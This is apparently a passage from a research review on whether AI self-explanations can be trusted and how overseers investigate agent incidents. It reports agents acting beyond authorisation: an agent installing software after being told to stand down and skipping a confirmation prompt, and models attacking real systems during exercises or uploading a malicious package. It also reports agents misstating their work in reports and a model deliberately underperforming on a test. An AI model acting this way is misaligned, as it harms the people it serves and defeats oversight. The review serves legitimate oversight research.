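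Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, instead trained a separate adapter for each model, using the data that had given the model its habit. They asked eight models 100 questions about their behaviour, five times each. On average, at least one of the five answers was correct for 66% of questions, compared with 39% for Shenoy and colleagues' adapter. False descriptions of a habit made up 29% of all answers, compared with 59% for the earlier adapter. Both kinds of adapter learn from answers that describe something unusual, which may encourage a model to report a habit whether or not it has one, much as a "why" question encourages it to give a reason.

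One of the models had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a secret trigger. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested copies saved at different points in its training. Early copies had seen some of the same data but had barely learned the habit, and they described it in response to at most 8% of questions. Copies saved after the habit was established described it in response to more than 50%. The reports therefore seem to depend on what the model has learned, not just on what its data contained. However, the method finds the internal pattern associated with the habit and trains the adapter to strengthen it, so this is weak evidence that a model could find the pattern unaided. The result also concerns a habit learned in training, which is different from the cause of one particular answer.

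### Correct reports that bypass the model's state

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) identifies a risk in all such training. A model trained on examples of correct self-reports may learn to produce them without using the internal state they describe, a problem the study calls causal bypass. Intervening on the state during training reduces the problem, because when researchers change the state but not the text, only a report that depends on the state can stay correct.

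Singh and colleagues found that the text alone often reveals the answer. In earlier experiments, models had appeared to report on their own activity by predicting labels that researchers had derived from it. A simple classifier that saw only the input predicted these labels at least as well. When Singh and colleagues used labels that didn't follow the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always giving the most common answer.

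Several recent methods reward agreement between what a model says about itself and what it does. *Self-CTRL* (2026) asks a model how it handles, for example, requests involving discrimination, and rewards a description that predicts its responses to real requests. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general version, in which a function φ gives 0 when two outputs are consistent and −1 when they are not, and training tries to raise the average score.

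Training can make a model's description of its behaviour match the behaviour itself by changing either one, but only changing the description gives a truer account of how the model already behaves. Pres and colleagues also warn that a model might become so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they would combine this training with rewards for being helpful and specific.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets a stricter target, M = I, where M is whether an explanation mentions a factor and I is whether changing that factor changes the decision. The reward encourages a model to mention real influences and leave out irrelevant ones. It could discourage an assistant from citing the page limit if the limit had made no difference. An invented request, such as "you asked me to leave out the career break", would count as a false mention even without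 rerunning the model.

### Training for who said what

No published method appears to train a chatbot to report accurately who said what in its conversation. The most direct test is the word-pair experiment by Ranjan and colleagues, who regard misattribution as a safety failure as well as poor performance.

Researchers have worked on related problems. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a small model that keeps notes on conversations between several people, with quotations linked to their source, but it assumes the speaker labels it receives are correct. *M3-SLU* (2025) tests models on long conversations and finds that they can capture what people said but consistently fail to track who said it, even with accurate transcripts. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) checks summaries of dialogues for errors that include naming the wrong speaker and reporting a statement nobody made. *From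 Implicit to Explicit* (2025) improves models' ability to recognise their own writing, but not to recall who made a request.

Training a model to attribute requests correctly should be easier than training it to report the causes of its behavior, because the log contains the right answer. The examples would have to include requests from the user, the assistant, a tool and the harness, as well as requests that nobody made. If most of them showed false claims about the user, the model might learn to answer "you didn't ask for that" even when the user had asked. The trainers would also need to correct any misleading role tags the harness had put in the logs, or the model would learn to make the same mistakes.

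## What can an overseer learn by asking a model about itself?

People already act on models' accounts of themselves, whether or not anyone has trained the models to give true ones. Users ask a chatbot why it did something, investigators question an agent after an accident, and developers interview a model before release. Agents also report that a person has approved what they are about to do. Each case is prone to different errors.

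### Where people rely on the answers

The usual danger for a user who asks "why" is being told the wrong cause and then fixing the wrong thing. An applicant who believes the assistant cut the paragraph about their career break because of the page limit will lift the limit, and may lose the paragraph again. If the real cause was a rule in the website's system prompt and the assistant denies having one, the applicant may keep rewording a request that didn't cause the problem. If the assistant invents a request for the cut, the applicant could become convinced that they typed something careless, and so not report the problem.

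Users also depend on the reports that agents write when they finish a job. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares these reports with records of what the agents did, and finds that the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. When an agent had departed from its plan, its report made the work sound closer to the plan than it was, and this discrepancy grew with the size of the departure. Users are unlikely to ask about an action they never hear of, so even a user who questions everything in the report will miss many errors.

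Relying on a model's account of its own beliefs can lead an overseer to misjudge the cause of an accident. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude's reasoning regularly treated the internet as part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Further tests suggested that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way. An overseer who accepted the July explanation could have fixed the network and left the model unchanged.

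Interviews before release are harder to check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report published with the model in April, describes automated and manual interviews about the model's circumstances, as well as assessments by a clinical psychiatrist and an outside research group, Eleos AI Research. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reported similar interviews and included the model's own review of its alignment assessment. These interviews mostly concern the model's welfare, so there is usually no log to check the answers against. Anthropic instead compares them with the model's behaviour and with internal activity associated with emotions.

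The most dangerous error in an interview would be a false denial. If a model denied a tendency to take reckless shortcuts and the developer believed it, the developer might release it with too few safeguards. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, warned in a review of Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 that the model might notice when it was being tested, which could weaken the alignment assessment's results. An interview about the model itself is hard to disguise as ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Claude Mythos 5 showed in one of the incidents. This was a failure of the tests as a whole, not of the interviews in particular. In its later assessment of Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, partly because of the incidents.

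Interviewers can get sources wrong too. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed an Opus 4.6 quotation that it had credited to Mythos Preview.

An agent's claim that somebody approved an action can do the most immediate harm, because a person or program may let the action go ahead. The agent may have invented the approval or written it itself, as Claude did before it published Dwyer's draft. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the exercise's fictional target. Researchers replayed the transcript, paused it at various points and asked the model whether it was authorised to access the system. It answered yes in 75% of samples. When they asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. An overseer who had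 asked only the first question would probably have let the attack continue.

### Checking one agent's explanation

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident that shows how an investigator could check such a claim. A university lab used six AI agents for its daily work. One of them, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, recommended the "immediate installation" of a developer tool. An oversight agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 objected, and the head of the lab agreed to wait. The oversight agent then told the first agent to stand down, and the first agent acknowledged the message.

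Six hours later, the head of the lab sent the first agent a social media thread about the same tool, for discussion, and asked for the day's insights. The agent presented the tool as the answer to the lab's technical problems. The head replied "Continué", meaning that the agent should keep talking. The agent answered in Spanish, "With your approval, I will proceed to install", and ran the first command in the same turn. Within about ten minutes it had installed 107 components, overwritten the registry of the lab's own tools and attempted an installation that needed administrator rights. The head told it to stop and asked why it was installing something he hadn't approved. The agent replied that it had misread "continué" as permission.

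An investigator should first save everything the model received, including the system prompt, hidden insertions and tool results, before the harness shortens or replaces any of it. Cuadros and Maiga had chat logs, the command history, messages between the agents and the configuration files. The configuration contained an instruction to "Be resourceful before asking", which the agent hadn't mentioned in its first explanation. Their list of sources doesn't include the exact text the model received just before the installation, which would show whether the order to stand down was still in its context.

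The files matter as well as the messages. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, recommends saving snapshots of the file system because investigators may be unable to recreate the situation without them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) links each possible cause of an incident to the information needed to test it, which could help a company decide in advance what to keep. Even with a complete record of what could have influenced the model, investigators can't tell from the record alone which parts did.

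The investigator can then ask the agent to quote the message that approved the installation and say who wrote it and when. This makes a vague claim of permission specific enough to check with a search. The question needs neutral wording. When Anthropic's researchers asked Opus 4.7 who had authorised it, they also asked what it should do if it couldn't point to a specific grant. The model may have conceded partly because the wording implied that there was no such grant.

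In the lab's case, a search of the log finds "continué" where the agent said it was, in a message from the head of the lab, so the agent neither invented the message nor credited it to the wrong person. But the search doesn't show that the word meant approval. Cuadros and Maiga say the head habitually used it to mean "go on", though they accept that it was ambiguous after the agent had just promoted the tool. The investigator also has to look for messages the agent didn't cite. A search for "continué" alone would miss the order to stand down, which shows that the head had decided against installing the tool.

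The agent's own line, "With your approval", could also mislead the investigator. If the harness later shortened the conversation and kept that line but dropped the exchange before it, the record would appear to contain an approval. The investigator therefore has to trace the claimed approval back to something the head of the lab wrote.

Even a message the agent quotes accurately may not have caused its action. To test that, the investigator would restore the lab's files in an isolated copy, replay the conversation up to the head's reply, and let the agent continue many times. Half of the runs would use the reply "continué", and the rest would use one that couldn't be taken as approval, such as "Tell me more about the first problem." Deleting the reply altogether would leave the agent with nothing to answer. If the agent installed the tool about equally often either way, the reply it cited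 would have made little difference.

Cuadros and Maiga didn't run such a test, and they acknowledge that a single case can't show what caused the installation. The social media thread, the instruction to be resourceful and the agent's earlier enthusiasm for the tool are all possible causes. Removing them one at a time might not identify the cause, because if the thread and "continué" were each sufficient to set off the installation, it would still happen with either one removed.

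Anthropic ran such tests on its incidents. It replayed part of the Opus 4.7 transcript with different information added and measured how often the model went on to interact with the real company's system.

| Information added | Continued with the real system |
| --- | --- |
| None | About 69% |
| A domain record showing that the business was years old | About 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | About 23% |
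| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

After the notice, nearly all the remaining activity was reading rather than trying to change anything. Opus 4.7 was wrong to say it had permission, but its mistaken belief that it did seems to have been part of the cause. An explanation can therefore be wrong about the record and still help explain the behaviour.

The same method gave less support to the explanation from Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while repeatedly describing the internet as simulated. When the model was about to commit to this plan, the researchers added evidence that the target was real. The share of runs in which it acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the added evidence. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when told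 explicitly that it had reached a live system on the public internet. Its stated belief may have made some difference, but much less than its reasoning suggested.

Reruns can also mislead. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it of the permitted targets immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model tends to continue whatever it has been doing. If so, a rerun that starts late in a session may make the original cause look unimportant, because the model's earlier actions are enough to keep it going.

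Finally, the investigator can give the records to another model, leave out the agent's explanation, and ask why the agent installed the tool. Any competent reader could suggest that the agent took "continué" as approval, since its next message said "With your approval", so that part of the explanation isn't evidence of special knowledge. In a later debrief, however, the agent said it had already concluded that the lab's systems were "brittle" before the thread arrived. The published log shows it calling them brittle only afterwards, so another model couldn't have learned of the earlier conclusion from that log. The investigator could look for it in any reasoning saved from earlier that day. If none survives, the detail may be a true report or an invention.

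Another model may describe an action more frankly than the model that took it. Anthropic put the same questions to nine models about the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its plan. Mythos 5 said the reasoning was biased in about 23% of its answers, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 said so in nearly all of theirs. Anthropic cautions that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 might be less forthcoming about their own actions. An outside model can also be swayed by the reasoning it reads. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when it saw only the actions. It is therefore worth asking for a second opinion based only on the agent's actions.

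### Leads or evidence?

Asking a question takes far less work than rerunning an incident, and the answer may suggest a cause that no investigator would have considered. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* makes a similar case for reading a model's chain of thought. It argues that even a perfect system for answering yes-or-no questions about a model wouldn't be enough, because investigators first need to know which questions to ask. In one of its examples, DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test, often because it took a document about the consequences of a high score as an instruction to underperform. Someone who saw only the low score might have suspected a hidden motive.

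The post also describes how to follow up such a lead. The researchers gave the model Kimi K2 Thinking a small coding job that it couldn't finish properly without fixing many existing errors. In 13% of runs it found a way around them, against its instructions, and its reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work". The researchers treated this explanation as a hypothesis to test. When there were fewer errors, the model took the shortcut less often, as expected if the amount of work was the reason. If it had thought the errors should be left alone, it should sometimes have said so when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did. Together, these results are much stronger evidence of laziness than the model's remark alone.

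Both leads came from reasoning the models wrote while working. A later answer is weaker evidence of how a model made a decision, but it can still be informative. In its reasoning during the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised signs of the real internet after only about one in every 100 actions. Yet when researchers paused the replay shortly after the model had decided to upload the package and questioned it, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model knew it might cause harm, which would have been hard to tell from the reasoning alone.

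The model's answers changed depending on how and when it was asked. It admitted possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the exchange as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When it did admit a risk and they asked why it was continuing, it switched in 56% of cases to claiming that everything was certainly simulated. As Anthropic points out, at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of what the model believed. An investigator who asked only once couldn't tell whether the answer they got was honest.

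The lab's agent also gave conflicting accounts. About 18 hours after the incident, it reported unprompted to the oversight agent that the installation had failed because a component was missing. It didn't mention that nobody had authorised the installation. In the later debrief, it described the same events as a serious violation and accused itself of "motivated reasoning". Cuadros and Maiga conclude that investigators should use structured questions rather than rely on what an agent volunteers. That is sensible for gathering leads, but the second account isn't necessarily truer. By then the head of the lab had told the agent he hadn't approved the installation, and his questions shaped its answers. Cuadros and Maiga treat the debrief as secondary to the logs.

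A good confession can also draw attention away from the damage. Brinsa argues in *Confession Is Not a Bug Fix* that an incident review must establish what failed and whether the correction works, and that an apology can establish neither. In the lab, the agent admitted its error almost at once, but the first clean-up removed only one of the components it had installed. The other 107 and the damaged registry remained until a fuller review three days after the incident.

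A more basic objection to treating explanations as evidence is that a model computes its explanation separately from its decision. *What Would Falsify It?* argues that reading more transcripts can't show whether the two computations are connected. This matters a great deal if the overseer intends to accept the explanation without testing it, but much less if the explanation is only a lead, because a rerun can confirm a suggested cause however the model came up with it.

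Anthropic's researchers say they have more experience interpreting the models' reasoning and answers to follow-up questions, so they trust these more than reruns or readings of internal activity. But they had to withdraw their July explanation because it relied on what Claude had said. Experience interpreting self-reports doesn't give researchers an error rate. A self-report can count as evidence when they know how often similar reports are wrong in similar conditions, as OpenAI measured for its trained confessions. Such figures rarely exist for an agent's explanation of an unusual accident, so an overseer should treat that explanation as a lead to investigate.

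A model's explanation can't establish bad intent either. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents at four companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes fabricating results or hiding what they had done. In such cases an overseer has reason to doubt a harmless explanation. But *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming behaviours that closer investigation found to have benign explanations, such as confusion over conflicting instructions. Believing a model's self-accusation could be as serious a mistake as believing its excuses.

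### Keeping the record outside the model

Overseers would need to ask agents fewer of these questions if other software recorded who requested and approved each action. Many systems keep only part of that record. In an example from a talk at the IETF, which develops internet standards, a user asks an agent to refund up to $50 on one order, and the payment system then refunds $5,000 on another. The payment system had checked the caller's identity and a token that allowed the caller to make payments in general, but neither showed that the user had approved this refund. The talk proposes recording the origin of a request and the user's consent while both can still be verified, then passing that record to the system that carries out the action.

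Fortune (2026) describes a similar gap in agents that shop for people. A user may have given an application standing permission weeks ago, and its token may still allow a purchase today, whatever the user has just asked for. Investigators can identify the transaction and the agent from payment records, but they still need evidence that the user authorised that particular task.

A chatbot's harness could keep a comparable record of the conversation where the model couldn't edit it. As each passage arrived, the harness would record whether it was typed by the user, inserted as a reminder, returned by a tool or written by the model. The "user" label isn't precise enough for this because it covers several of these sources. An overseer could then check a claim like "you asked me to" against the record. If the harness also kept the original messages after shortening the context, the overseer could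 tell whether the user had made a request that was no longer in the context or the model had invented it.

Approvals need a further safeguard, because a person can agree to a misleading description. Weng (2026) explains in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that coding agents often ask the user to confirm a risky action, but the agent itself writes the summary the user sees. Weng proposes a property called consent integrity, which requires that the action that runs be the one the person approved, and has built a small prototype. Cuadros and Maiga recommend that approvals come from outside the agent, that each higher level of access require a separate approval, and that software keep enforcing any earlier refusal.

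In the lab, such a system would have held back the installation command, shown the head what it would do and reminded him of the earlier decision to wait. The command would have run only after he confirmed it through the software, so "continué" in the chat would have had no effect. The installer did have a confirmation prompt, but the agent reran the command with an option that skips it. After the incident, the lab updated the agent's configuration with a zero-tolerance policy on system changes, which the agent acknowledged. If the policy is only an instruction to the model, it has the same weakness as the order to stand down, which the agent had also acknowledged.

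Confirmation by software can prove that someone pressed a button, but not that they read or understood the request. Claude Code users have reported that a stray click counted as an answer. People who face constant prompts may also confirm them out of habit. Every confirmation interrupts the work, so it makes most sense before actions that are hard or impossible to undo, such as deleting a database or sending a payment.
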